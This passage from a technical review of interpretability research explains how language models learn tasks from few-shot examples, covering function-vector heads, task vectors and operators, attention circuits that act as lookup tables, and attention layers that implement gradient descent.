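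Yin and Steinhardt also followed the heads through training in seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which declined as their function-vector scores rose, and no head changed in the opposite direction. Induction may be a stepping stone towards the more complex function-vector mechanism. Alternatively, these heads may do both jobs, with their induction scores falling as their attention becomes more varied. Yin and Steinhardt favour the first explanation, partly because function-vector heads with low induction scores also matter. But some function-vector heads never had high induction scores, so induction can't be a necessary stage for every head. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when the induction heads appeared, long before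 most function-vector heads did, so other components must have supported the early ability.

### How the examples add up

A function vector averaged over many prompts does not reveal how one prompt produces it. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* measures a separate vector for each prompt and then breaks it into contributions from the examples. To find the contribution vᵢ of example i, the experimenters let the final separator attend only to that example and the query. They then fitted

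v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

with one weight for each position in the prompt, using the same weights for a whole batch of prompts. The reconstructed vectors pointed in almost the same direction as the real ones, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925, and explained at least 87.5% of their variance. They also recovered most of the original vector's effect when added to a prompt without examples. Most of these results come from Gemma-2-2b, a small model from Google, with three to ten examples.

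Some of this additivity is built into attention, because a head's output is a weighted sum of values from different positions. But the contributions come from separate runs and pass through several layers, either of which could have made them interact, so the result still shows that one example can suggest a task without the others.

The examples do affect one another's weights. The experimenters used prompts with two ambiguous examples for every unambiguous one. In a capitalisation task, an input that is already in capitals is ambiguous because it also fits the task "copy the input". The function-vector heads paid more attention to the unambiguous examples, even when the experimenters stopped the examples from attending to each other. Replacing the keys of the ambiguous examples with keys from unambiguous ones removed this preference. When the examples could attend to each other, the heads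 concentrated more of their attention on the unambiguous ones. In ordinary prompts, where every example is unambiguous, the same interaction spread attention more evenly and reduced the advantage of the most recent examples.

*How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* attributes the most consistent improvement in the vector to this redirection of attention. Changes in what each example contributes help less consistently. This is a modest form of learning from the prompt, in which the model uses the same heads throughout to weigh the evidence about what the task is.

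### Heads that work against the right answer

Not every head that responds to the examples helps. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, studied three Pythia models with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters on prompts such as

```
3,5,A 1,2,B 4,5,A 2,3,B 6,3,
```

The hidden rule here is that the label is A if the two numbers add up to more than 7, so the answer is A. One family of tasks used four such rules, and another used divisibility of the sum.

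Wang shortlisted heads whose direct contribution to the answer's score depended on the labels in the examples. He then compared pairs of prompts with the same query but different rules, and measured how far each head alone moved the output towards the right answer for the original rule. He called a head a writer if it accounted for at least 5% of the difference between the two prompts, and a canceller if it moved the output at least 5% the wrong way. Across the six combinations of model and task family, he counted 54 writers and 27 cancellers, with some heads counted once for each task.

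Setting the cancellers' outputs to zero raised accuracy on new prompts in all six combinations, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points, while doing the same to the writers lowered it by 0.6 to 23.4 points. In the smallest model, on the first family of rules, removing the writers reduced the correct label's log-probability advantage by 0.25 nats, and removing the cancellers increased it by 0.29. Removing both groups barely changed it, so ablating them only together could have suggested that none of these heads mattered.

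The models were poor at these tasks, though. With two possible labels, the smallest was right only 54.6% of the time before the ablation and 61.4% afterwards. When Wang replaced the cancellers' outputs with their averages instead of zeros, accuracy changed by between −0.2 and +7.4 points, so the benefit depends somewhat on the ablation method. His measure also tracks what a head adds directly to the answer, whereas a function vector, as Todd and colleagues describe it, works through later layers. The writers are therefore not necessarily the heads that the average indirect effect would select.

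The heads' roles also depend on the task. A group of cancellers from one of the rule tasks supported correct answers when Wang tested it on antonyms, but still suppressed them on capitals. Training therefore probably did not produce a fixed set of heads that always counteract the examples.

### The same task in a different format

If a function vector represented "find the opposite" in general, it should be similar whether the prompt is an open question or multiple choice. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) tested this with seven relations, such as antonyms and cause and effect, each in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple choice in English. In four models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, the function vectors for a relation from open questions were nearly orthogonal to those from multiple choice, and the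 vectors grouped more by format than by relation.

They then looked for heads whose outputs did group by relation. For each head, they compared its outputs on all pairs of prompts and calculated how well the similarities predicted which prompts shared a relation. They call the sum of the best heads' outputs a concept vector. These heads were at similar depths to the function-vector heads but were mostly different ones. The top 20 of each kind had between zero and four heads in common, depending on the model.

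To compare the effects, Opiełka and colleagues used prompts that showed three antonym pairs followed by two translations into French. For "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave a 49% probability to the start of the French translation and 2% to "sweet". Adding an antonym vector changed this as follows:

| Source of the vector | Function vector: largest increase | Concept vector: largest increase |
|---|---|---|
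| Open questions in English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| Open questions in French | start of a French antonym, +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

The function vector from the multiple-choice prompts contains the instruction to begin an answer with a bracket, so it is closer to "produce this kind of output next" than to an abstract idea of opposites. This is compatible with the earlier success in ordinary sentences, because Todd and colleagues took their vectors from open-ended word pairs and tested them where a single English word was again a suitable continuation. They also tried 20 other templates for the pairs. Accuracy without examples averaged 40.0% and varied widely between templates.

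The concept vectors were more consistent across formats, but they generally had smaller effects and almost none in prompts without examples. When Opiełka and colleagues patched activations between formats, they again identified function-vector heads rather than concept-vector heads. These models therefore contain a format-independent representation of the relation, but it isn't the main thing that makes them perform the task.

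### A mapping that one vector cannot express

There may also be a limit on which tasks one vector can carry. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* proposes that an injected task vector acts like a single example, blended from the real ones. Put the example inputs in the columns of a matrix X and their answers in the columns of Y. With blending weights β, the combined example has input x* = Xβ and answer y* = Yβ. In a simplified transformer without a softmax, a prompt containing only this example gives the following prediction for a query x, up to a constant:

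ŷ = y*(x*·x) = (y*x*ᵀ)x

The matrix y*x*ᵀ has rank one, which means that it sends every query to a multiple of the same vector y*.

Now take the task of swapping the case of a letter, so that "a" becomes "A" and "A" becomes "a". Represent "a" by (1, 0) and "A" by (0, 1). The only matrix that swaps them is

[0 1]
[1 0]

This matrix has rank two. A rank-one matrix sends every vector onto a single line through the origin, so it can swap the two letters only if their vectors are equal or exact opposites. Adding a fixed vector d cannot swap two different letters either, because if a + d = A and A + d = a, then 2d = 0 and a = A.

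The experiment used Llama-7B with ten examples in each prompt:

| Task | Accuracy with examples | Accuracy with a task vector |
|---|---|---|
| a → A | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| A → a | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Both directions mixed | 1.00 | 0.55 |

On the mixed task, the model with the vector could produce the right letter but could not determine its case. Copying and antonyms still worked, at 0.98 and 0.73. These two tasks roughly match the two exceptions in the proof, because copying leaves a vector unchanged and an antonym's vector may be close to the negative of the original word's vector.

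The proof does not fully explain this failure. Taken literally, it would also rule out turning 26 letters into 26 different capitals, because all the outputs of a rank-one map lie on one line. Yet the model gets 91% of these capitals right when given the vector, so other parts of the model must be supplying the individual letters. Later nonlinear layers could, in principle, also respond to a single vector that represented "swap the case". The experiment suggests that the arrow in these prompts does not hold such a vector, or that the model cannot use it without the examples.

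Using more task vectors improves accuracy slightly. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* also tests two-way tasks in Llama-13B with four examples in the prompt. Average accuracy was 67.2% without a vector, 70.4% with one at the last arrow and 72.5% with one at every arrow.

Failures also occur on tasks unrelated to swapping. In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) used sentences such as "I do not call customer service often" to test two tasks, picking out the negating word and identifying the part of the sentence it negates. On the first task, function and task vectors reached up to about 90% accuracy in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3-4B. On the second, accuracy was between 0 and 50%, even though Yanaka and Yamamoto only tested sentences that the models got right with ten examples. The negated part usually has several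 words, so the longer answer may be part of the problem.

### Task operators

Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, replaced the single added vector with a change to every attention head. Their method starts from an exact identity. Suppose a head at the final arrow puts 70% of its attention on the examples and 30% on the query and other tokens. Call the second share w. Let u′ be the output the head would produce if it could not attend to the examples, and let b be the weighted sum of the values it takes from them. Its actual output is then

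u = w u′ + b

Here w is 0.3, so the examples both add something new, b, and reduce what the head would otherwise have contributed. A function vector reproduces only the addition of b.

One can also write this as a change of weights. A layer joins the outputs of its heads into one vector U and multiplies it by an output matrix W_O. If D is a diagonal matrix containing the scaling factors, and B contains the added terms, then

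W_O U = (W_O D)U′ + W_O B

The layer acts as if the examples had changed its output matrix from W_O to W_O D and added a constant. As with the equivalence of Dherin and colleagues, the formula by itself proves little, because it holds for any attention pattern. More usefully, w and b are fairly stable across queries for the same task, so Xiong and colleagues could average them over several queries and reuse the averages in prompts without examples. They applied the averages at every layer and to every part of the query, and kept applying them while the model wrote its answer.

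They compared this operator with task vectors, function vectors and two other methods on eight tasks, from translation to mathematical reasoning, in four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The operator had the highest accuracy in nearly every combination of task and model, except where the examples helped little or made the model worse. On simple tasks such as changing letters to uppercase, older methods recovered much of the benefit. Fixed vectors did worse on tasks where the answer depends on details of the input.

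An operator stores far more numbers than one vector, so its better accuracy doesn't prove it is closer to what the model normally does. But Xiong and colleagues also switched the operator off at one layer and token at a time, and found that its effect came from relatively few places, which differed between tasks. This counts against the idea that one location always holds the complete task.

### A new state for old components

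The model computes a new vector from the prompt, but the vector isn't a new mechanism for naming capitals. When a vector from examples about other countries makes a model answer "Nairobi" for Kenya, the knowledge that Nairobi is Kenya's capital still comes from the weights. The vector's dependence on later layers supports this interpretation, and so does the finding that the same ten heads in GPT-J supply different vectors for different tasks. Function vectors are therefore good evidence that the prompt produces a state that trained components use, but weak evidence that it builds a new subnetwork.

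That state can be more complex than the word "setting" suggests. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* covers small transformers trained from scratch to infer a linear function from examples. Each prompt used a new function with randomly chosen coefficients, so the model could not select one from a list. In a three-layer model, a transferred vector gave a mean squared error of about 0.25, compared with 1.2 for random predictions. The vector must have contained some information about the coefficients, not only the name of a known task.

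Even there, the model could solve the task without forming a distinct task vector. When vectors did form, the model was less accurate using them than using the full set of examples. They appeared only with a particular prompt format and were generally less distinct in deeper models. Adding a training objective for answering from the vector alone made the vectors much stronger. Without that objective, nothing in training particularly favours storing everything the model learns from a prompt in one place.

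## Mapping the whole circuit behind a few-shot answer

A task vector captures only one step in the computation that leads from the examples to the answer. To find out whether a prompt engages a subnetwork with clear boundaries, researchers have to trace the whole computation, disable the parts of the model it doesn't use, and check that the model still answers correctly. They can then compare the circuit they found with the circuits for other tasks.

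### How the examples reach the answer

In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) traced how information flows between the positions of a prompt in Gemma-2 2B. They used five tasks that the model does well: copying a word, capitalising it, putting a verb into the past tense, naming a country's capital and naming a person's sport.

In their analysis, a connection from position A to position B consists of the keys and values that B reads from A. They cut it by replacing these with keys and values from a prompt of random words, in every layer and head at once. Other positions still read A's real keys and values. The random prompt had the same separators and number of tokens, so a cut removed the content of an example but not the signs that the prompt was a list of pairs.

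As before, xᵢ and yᵢ are the input and output of example i, and xₙ₊₁ is the query. Write t for the last separator. The simplest candidate circuit has three kinds of connection:

xᵢ → yᵢ  yᵢ → t  xₙ₊₁ → t

Each output collects information about its own example, and the last separator then combines the outputs with the query. Bakalova and colleagues call this the parallel circuit, because no example can affect another. With all other connections cut, the model kept at least 85% of its accuracy on three tasks but less than 60% on the capitalisation and capitals tasks. The missing connections ran between examples, from one input to the next and from one output to later ones. When the researchers added these where a task needed them, every circuit reached at least 90% of the full model's accuracy on ten-example prompts. The same circuits reached 90% in the versions of Gemma-2 with 9 and 27 billion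 parameters.

The model therefore works in two steps. In the lower half of the layers, the examples pick up information from one another (contextualisation). In the middle and upper layers, the last separator gathers the results (aggregation), mostly through connections that include the function-vector heads.

To find out what a connection carries, Bakalova and colleagues replaced its content with content from other prompts. Replacing one list of countries and capitals with another made no difference to aggregation, so the model does not need the particular words. Aggregation failed when real countries were paired with the wrong capitals, such as France with London. The exception was the task of naming a person's sport, where wrong pairings preserved over 90% of the accuracy. That task required only the information that the inputs were people and the outputs were sports. The connections between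 examples mostly carried this sort of information about types.

Contextualisation matters most when the examples are ambiguous. The past tense of "put" is "put", so a pair like this fits both the past-tense task and copying. Bakalova and colleagues built prompts in which seven of the ten examples were ambiguous in this way:

| Connections left in place | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All | 95% |
| Parallel circuit | 56% |
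| Parallel circuit, plus links between neighbouring inputs and neighbouring outputs | 68% |
| Parallel circuit, plus a larger set that includes the separators | 89.9% |

On ordinary past-tense prompts, the parallel circuit had scored 93%.

Changing what the last separator read from the ambiguous examples had little effect, which suggests that the clear examples don't work by correcting the ambiguous ones. But accuracy dropped sharply when the separator's information about the clear examples came from a prompt in which every example was clear. The clear examples must therefore contribute something extra when ambiguous ones surround them. This may be extra attention, since *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* found that function-vector heads attend more to unambiguous examples when the examples can attend to each other. Bakalova and colleagues replaced keys and values together, so their test can't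 show whether the clear examples attract more attention or pass on different information.

Cho and colleagues had proposed a circuit for text classification in 2024. As Bakalova and colleagues describe it, each label receives an encoding of the text before it, and the model then copies the labels of the texts most similar to the query. Cho and colleagues showed that removing these connections hurts the model, but did not show that the connections are enough by themselves. Bakalova and colleagues found no sign of the similarity step in their five tasks. When they replaced the keys or the queries used in aggregation with those from other valid prompts, accuracy hardly changed.

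Both accounts could be right, because the tasks differ. Every pair in the capitals prompt shows the task equally well, whatever the query. When a model classifies texts with arbitrary labels, half of the examples may carry the wrong label for the query, so the model has to select among them.

### A lookup table inside the prompt

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, mapped this kind of selection in three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters: Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Each prompt lists up to twelve labeled sentences, followed by a new sentence. For example, the label might be "foo" after a pleasant remark and "bar" after a complaint. Other tasks distinguish animals from food, English from Spanish, or questions from statements. The models cannot have learned during training that "bar" means a complaint, so these prompts are a harder test than the capitals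 prompt.

Gao and Gao measured the margin, which is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label, in nats. In Qwen3-4B they assigned these roles to heads:

| Heads | Where they act | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Writers (about 20) | Labels, layers 10–23 | Record the class of the sentence before each label |
| Duplicate-token heads (16) | Labels, layers 1–9 | Detect labels that have appeared before |
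| Pooling heads | Last arrow, layers 20–23 | Combine these detections into one signal, the gate |
| Query heads (2) | Last arrow, layers 22–23 | Encode the class of the new sentence |
| Readers (about 90) | Last arrow, upper layers | Find labels with a matching class and collect them |
| Copiers | Last arrow, last six layers | Turn the collected labels into scores |
| Brakes (24) | Last arrow, layers 22–34 | Push against the most recent label |

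These writers have a different function from the heads Wang called writers, which push the output directly towards the right answer. The brakes are more similar to the heads he called cancellers.

Two swaps support the idea of a lookup table. Exchanging "foo" and "bar" throughout the prompt, which reverses the correct answer, lowered the margin by 7.18 nats. When Gao and Gao transferred only the values that the eight sharpest readers take from the labels, the margin fell by 2.16. Transferring only the keys raised it by 0.56. They then kept the labels and replaced one sentence with a sentence of the other class, which lowered the margin by 2.87 nats. This time, transferring only the eight readers' keys lowered the margin by 0.55, while transferring only their values raised it by 0.10. Replacing a sentence with another of the same class changed the margin by only 0.08. The readers therefore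 use the class of the preceding sentence to find a label, then copy the label's identity.

This is very similar to an induction circuit, except that the heads match a class instead of a repeated token.

The readers also need a way to copy nothing. Their attention weights must sum to one, so they put unneeded attention on the first token of the prompt, known as the attention sink. Suppose the prompt has N labels, of which n_m match the query. If each matching label scores L and each other label scores 0, a reader gives the matching labels a total share of

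m = n_m e^L / (n_m e^L + (N − n_m) + n_rest + e^(L_sink))

Here L_sink is the score of the first token, and n_rest is the number of remaining positions. If the prompt contains only the first token and four labels, two of which match, then with L = 2 and L_sink = 4 the matching labels get 21% of the attention. If L_sink falls to 1, they get 76%.

The gate works mainly by lowering L_sink. In three of the readers, adding the gate at its natural strength lowered the sink's score relative to the matching labels by 1.75 to 3.65 nats. The gate normally opens when a label repeats, which fits the rise in accuracy with repetition. The model gave the right label about 20% of the time with one example per class, 60–80% with two, and 96% with six.

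The account has gaps. The formula matched the measured attention to within 0.1 for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen3-4B on twelve-example prompts, but the fitted values failed on prompts with eighteen examples. Removing the duplicate-token heads moved the gate only about halfway to its closed value, and Gao and Gao do not know what causes the rest of the shift. Keeping the gate signal out of the readers' queries removed only a quarter to a third of its effect on the answer. The gate is also much weaker in Llama-3.2-3B, which still gave a label on 67% of prompts without repeated labels, compared with 10% for Qwen3-4B.

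### Why the circuit needs so many heads

Removing 20 readers together lowered the margin by 0.74 nats, though no single reader accounted for more than 0.09. Removing 20 random heads had almost no effect. Removing the 24 brakes raised the margin by 1.39 nats and left the model biased towards whichever label came last. The brakes seem to correct the readers, which attend too much to recent examples.

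Gao and Gao attribute the number of heads involved to the limited strength of each one. No head directly adds more than 0.2 nats to the margin, so a change of 1.3 nats requires several. But limited strength is not the whole explanation, because amplifying a few readers did not fully replace the others. In prompts with the labels "zorp" and "quil", removing seventeen of the twenty readers lowered the margin by 0.89 nats, and making the remaining three four times as strong still left it 0.46 nats below normal. The removed readers must therefore carry information that these three lack.

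### Running the circuit alone

To test whether the circuit is sufficient, Gao and Gao kept its heads and replaced the output of every other head at the last arrow. They used either an average over prompts with the same labels or the output from another such prompt (resampling). Earlier positions ran normally, so the experiment tests how the model reads the lookup table but not how it builds it. With resampling, the margin changed as follows:

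| Model | Heads kept | Share of all heads | Change with zorp/quil labels | Change with foo/bar labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 79 | 7% | −0.47 | −0.28 |
| Qwen3-4B | 189 | 16% | +1.26 | +0.89 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 107 | 19% | +0.59 | +0.62 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 122 | 21% | +1.01 | +0.87 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 111 | 17% | +0.68 | +0.09 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 163 | 24% | +0.75 | +0.03 |

Random sets of the same size lost between 0.26 and 1.11 nats, so the named heads clearly did better when the replacements were averages over similar prompts. With averages over ordinary text, they did no better than random heads.

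Gao and Gao say that 79 heads preserve about 60% of the margin for both kinds of label, but their resampling figures give 59% for zorp/quil (0.67 of 1.14 nats) and 49% for foo/bar (0.27 of 0.55). They also mention a set of 91 heads, which they don't list, that kept 65% on zorp/quil labels and beat the intact model by 0.46 nats on foo/bar labels. The foo/bar result is close to the +0.49 they first reported for the 79 heads. They later withdrew that figure because they had taken the replacements from the same sentences with a different pair of labels. The 91-head result may have the same flaw.

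The smaller sets fall short mainly because of the early layers. Removing all the unnamed heads in the first twenty layers, again only at the last arrow, lowered the margin by 0.29 nats with zorp/quil labels and 0.16 with foo/bar. But when Gao and Gao removed the 640 heads in these layers one at a time, only one lowered the margin by more than 0.03 nats. Three more lowered it by 0.02 to 0.03, and the other 636 each changed it by less than 0.02. Adding the four strongest to the circuit did not close the gap. Together, the early heads help represent the new sentence, which Gao and Gao treat as input to the circuit rather than part of it. Otherwise, the circuit would have no clear lower boundary.

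The next 110 heads were found using prompts with meaningful labels, such as "animal" and "food". Gao and Gao ran each prompt once with sensible labels and once with the two labels swapped. Half the sum of the two margins measures how far the model follows the examples, because the effect of the words' meanings cancels out. In Qwen3-4B this was about 2.9 nats. The smaller circuit kept only a quarter of it, but with the 110 heads added, the loss was just 0.16. On foo/bar prompts, these heads attend to the labels in the same way and individually hardly matter, but adding all of them raised the isolated circuit's margin by more than a nat.

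The 189-head circuit has a margin of about 1.44 nats on foo/bar labels, compared with 0.55 in the intact model. The heads can therefore do the task, but a faithful copy of the model would have stayed near 0.55. The circuit's margin is higher partly because it leaves out many late heads that lower the margin in the intact model. Gao and Gao call the circuit complete in all three models, but "sufficient" would be more accurate.

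### Do different tasks use different circuits?

Even if a set of heads can do one task, other tasks may rely on different heads. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared circuits for six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions, in five models with up to 4 billion parameters. Their prompts asked for the answer directly without giving examples, so the results are only indirect evidence about in-context learning.

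For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they estimated how much every component mattered and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit then consisted of the components that appeared for at least half of the prompts. They did this with two methods, EAP-IG and RelP, which use gradients to approximate activation patching without a separate run for each component. They also repeated the analysis with individual MLP neurons in place of whole heads and MLP blocks:

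| Measure (EAP-IG / RelP) | Heads and MLP blocks | Individual neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of one prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% / 78.4% | 3.9% / 4.5% |
| Extra accuracy lost from removing the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 / 5.4 points | 29.4 / 26.8 points |

Whole components recur from prompt to prompt, but they are hardly specific to the task. Neurons are more specific, but few of them recur.

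Li and Subramani measured the overlap of two circuits A and B with the Jaccard index, |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|. For heads and MLP blocks, the EAP-IG circuits of two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average. The EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23. Changing the method therefore changed the circuit more than changing the task did, so comparing circuits from different papers is risky.

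Removing the components that two tasks shared hurt performance most on every task except addition. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six tasks shared 17 components: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One head was an attention sink, and the other two attended to whatever was relevant to the task. The model seems to need these components for almost anything it does.

The size of the units probably explains some of this overlap. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, 26 of them MLP blocks, so a circuit with a tenth of the components has about 23. In the Gemma models, EAP-IG circuits consisted almost entirely of MLP blocks. Two such circuits are almost certain to overlap, even if each task uses different neurons within the blocks.

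The type of head that matters most for a task can also differ between models. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) tested three models with about 1 billion active parameters on sentences where the model has to work out which of two people received an object. Removing previous-token heads lowered accuracy by 82 percentage points in Pythia 1B but raised it by 6 in OLMo 1B. Some heads in Pythia attended to the correct name, yet removing them made the model slightly better.

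### The same task in examples and instructions

A prompt can also set a task with an instruction, such as "The capital city of Japan is". If the heads belong to the task itself, prompts with instructions and prompts with examples should use the same heads. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, looked for heads whose output, converted into vocabulary scores, names the task. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one head gives "cities" when the prompt asks for a capital and "companies" when it asks who makes a product. The same head can therefore serve two tasks with different outputs, much as function-vector heads do.

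Across 17 tasks, an average of 73% of these heads were the same for examples and instructions. The criteria were fairly loose, because a head qualified if one of its ten highest-scoring words described the task in at least 10% of the prompts. Yang and colleagues counted only prompts that the model answered correctly.

Patching gives better evidence that the heads serve the same function for both prompt styles. Yang and colleagues averaged the heads' outputs over prompts of one style, scaled them up and inserted them into prompts that did not specify the task. Outputs from examples and from instructions improved accuracy to a similar degree, while outputs from a related task did not. The effect ranged from about 10% to 90% of the performance on a task.

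This seems to conflict with a 2025 result by Davidson and colleagues, who found mostly different function-vector heads for the two styles, according to Yang and colleagues. But the two groups selected heads differently. A model may well have some heads that represent the task in any style and others that depend on the format, as Opiełka and colleagues found when they compared open questions with multiple choice.

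### Recognising the task and remembering the pairs

Few-shot learning on a single task may also consist of separable jobs. *Task Schema and Binding* (Kim, 2025) distinguishes the task schema ("names go with sports") from the binding of particular pairs ("Tim goes with basketball"). To test for the schema, Kim took the output of a late MLP at the last token of one few-shot prompt and patched it into another. He measured the effect as a percentage of the probability that the examples normally add to the answer.

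In eight transformers, patching from a prompt with the same kind of task preserved an average of 113.8% of the examples' effect on name-to-sport prompts, while patching from a different kind preserved 0.9%. Values above 100% mean the patch had a stronger effect than the examples.

To test binding, Kim used two prompts that paired Tim with different sports and replaced the entire residual stream at the last token of one prompt with that from the other. The model then gave the other prompt's sport 62% of the time. Kim calls the two results a double dissociation, which normally means that one intervention disrupts only the first ability and another disrupts only the second. His tests do not quite establish this, because they patch different amounts of the model and measure success differently, and a whole residual stream carries the schema as well as the pair. Gao and Gao's label and sentence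 swaps separate their two kinds of information more cleanly, because they test keys and values at the same tokens.

"Schema" may also be too strong a word for what the late MLPs contain. A signal to output some sport would pass Kim's category test without representing the relation between names and sports. Bakalova and colleagues found that information about types was enough for Gemma-2 2B in their person-to-sport task, but not in their other four tasks, so sports may be an unusually easy case.

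### Shared parts with new contents

If the prompt built a circuit for the task, the model should be able to pick up rules that training had not prepared it for. Gao and Gao tested such rules, including ones based on a word's parity or its third letter. The models did not learn them from the examples, and the property was not linearly readable at the last arrow in any layer. When Gao and Gao wrote the missing class into the labels and the query by hand, accuracy on parity rose from 50% to 71%. The components that read the class could therefore use it once it was present, but the prompt could not make the model compute it. This is a correlation across a few rules, and other ways of presenting them might work better.

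The heads also keep their role beyond a single prompt. The 189 heads from the base version of Qwen3-4B still did the labelling task in the instruction-tuned version, where removing them hurt performance as much as removing every head. This fits much better with the view that the prompt recruits trained parts than with the view that it builds a circuit for the task.

"Recruited" still suggests a clearer boundary than the experiments show. Many of the same components also work on other tasks, hundreds of heads each contribute a little, and some heads that hardly matter individually with arbitrary labels become important with meaningful ones. Li and Subramani raise the possibility of redefining a circuit as a "soft" subgraph that varies with the input, which would fit these results. The prompt does build the content of the lookup table. The link between "bar" and complaints exists only in the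 activations at the labels, and another prompt can use the same heads to store the opposite link.

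## Regression in small transformers: the prompt as a temporary weight change

Gao and Gao's models could not learn a rule such as a word's parity from examples. Small transformers trained on regression, like those in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, can do something that looks more like learning. Every prompt uses a new random function, so the model has to work out the coefficients, or something equivalent, from the input-output pairs. In the simplest of these models, the examples have exactly the same effect as a weight change that we can write down.

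### One step of gradient descent in an attention layer

The ordinary way to fit a linear model ŷ = Wx to N pairs is gradient descent, which starts from some W and moves it in the direction that reduces the error fastest. With the loss

L(W) = (1/2N) Σᵢ ‖Wxᵢ − yᵢ‖²

one step with learning rate η changes the weights by

ΔW = −(η/N) Σᵢ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢᵀ

If W starts at zero, the new weights are (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢᵀ, and the prediction for a query x is

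ŷ = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ·x)

In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) showed that a single attention head can compute this prediction. They put each pair (xᵢ, yᵢ) into one token, set the output part of the query token to zero, and removed the softmax, which leaves linear attention. Suppose the head's queries and keys read only the x part of each token, its values read only the y part, and its output matrix multiplies by η/N. The head then adds (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ·x) to the empty slot in the query token, which is the prediction above. If W does not start at zero, the values have to carry the errors Wxᵢ − yᵢ instead of the outputs yᵢ.

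For example, take the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), and let η/N be 0.2. The weight after one step is 0.2 × (2×1 + 4×2) = 2.0, so the query 3 gives 6.0. With only the first pair, the weight is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 and the same query gives 1.2. With both pairs, one step finds the right weight only because 0.2 equals 1/(1² + 2²), the ideal factor for those inputs. The ideal factor for the first pair alone is 1, but the head cannot change its factor because training has fixed it in the weights.

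The matrix Σᵢ yᵢxᵢᵀ has the same form as the one an induction head without a softmax would apply. Researchers call such a matrix "fast weights" because it changes with every pair in the prompt. Earlier pairs stay in the sum even if later ones follow a different function.

### What training finds

Even if some set of weights would make a transformer perform gradient descent, training may never find it. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) makes this point about the whole line of research. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore also trained models and compared them with their construction. Each prompt contained ten input-output pairs from a new random linear function with ten input coordinates. For the comparison, they used one step of gradient descent with the best learning rate they could find.

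On 10,000 new functions, a trained linear attention layer made almost the same predictions as the gradient step. The similarity went beyond predictions:

- After a simple rescaling, the layer's weight matrices matched the construction, and a layer with the average of the two sets of weights had the same loss as either.
- On inputs larger than those in training, the layer and the gradient step got worse in the same way.
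- When the researchers applied the layer 50 times in a row, with its output scaled down to keep it stable, its loss fell along with that of repeated gradient steps.

The match between the weights is the most important of these results, because two different procedures can give the same answers on every task tested. The match also depends on training, since layers trained on a small fixed set of functions did not align with gradient descent, while those trained on several thousand aligned almost perfectly.

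Other architectures matched it less closely:

| Model | Closest match | Difference from plain gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| One linear attention layer | One step | Almost none |
| One linear layer applied twice | Two steps of a modified version, GD++ | Lower loss |
| Five different linear layers | Five steps of GD++, tuned for each layer | Lower loss |
| One softmax head | One step, roughly | Higher loss |
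| Two softmax heads | One step | Slightly higher loss |
| Linear attention with LayerNorm, the usual normalisation step | One or two steps | Higher loss |

GD++ transforms the inputs before each step:

xⱼ ← (I − γXXᵀ)xⱼ

The columns of X are the example inputs, and γ is a learned number. Gradient descent is slow when the loss is much steeper in one direction than in another, because a learning rate that is safe in the steep direction is too small for the flatter one. The transformation changes a steepness of λ to λ(1 − γλ)². With γ = 0.1, steepnesses of 4 and 1 become 1.44 and 0.81, so their ratio falls from 4 to about 1.8 and one learning rate suits both.

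The softmax causes a different problem. For small scores s, eˢ is roughly 1 + s, so each attention weight contains a constant that is not part of the gradient descent update. A second head can subtract it. When von Oswald and colleagues trained two softmax heads, the unwanted parts of the heads' weights almost cancelled. For classification, *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes that softmax transformers may use gradient descent with a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are.

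Researchers disagree about what to call the procedure in deeper models. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that transformers use a second-order method, which takes the curvature of the loss into account, instead of gradient descent. For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), a full second-order step divides 2×1 + 4×2 by 1² + 2² and gets 2. With only the first pair, it divides 2 by 1 and again gets 2, where the fixed gradient step got 0.4. GD++ lies between the two methods, since von Oswald and colleagues note that its transformation resembles the start of a series for the matrix inverse that a second-order step needs. The two positions may therefore differ less than they appear to. In the five-layer model, the simple rescaling no longer made the weights interchangeable with the construction, so the evidence there for a particular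 algorithm depends more on the model's behaviour.

Putting x and y in one token is also unrealistic, because a language model reads an input and its output as separate tokens. With separate tokens, a two-layer model matched one gradient step instead of two. Shortly before the loss dropped during training, the first layer's output at each token began to depend on the next token. Von Oswald and colleagues take this as evidence that the first layer joins each input to its output and the second does the regression, a split similar to that in an induction circuit.

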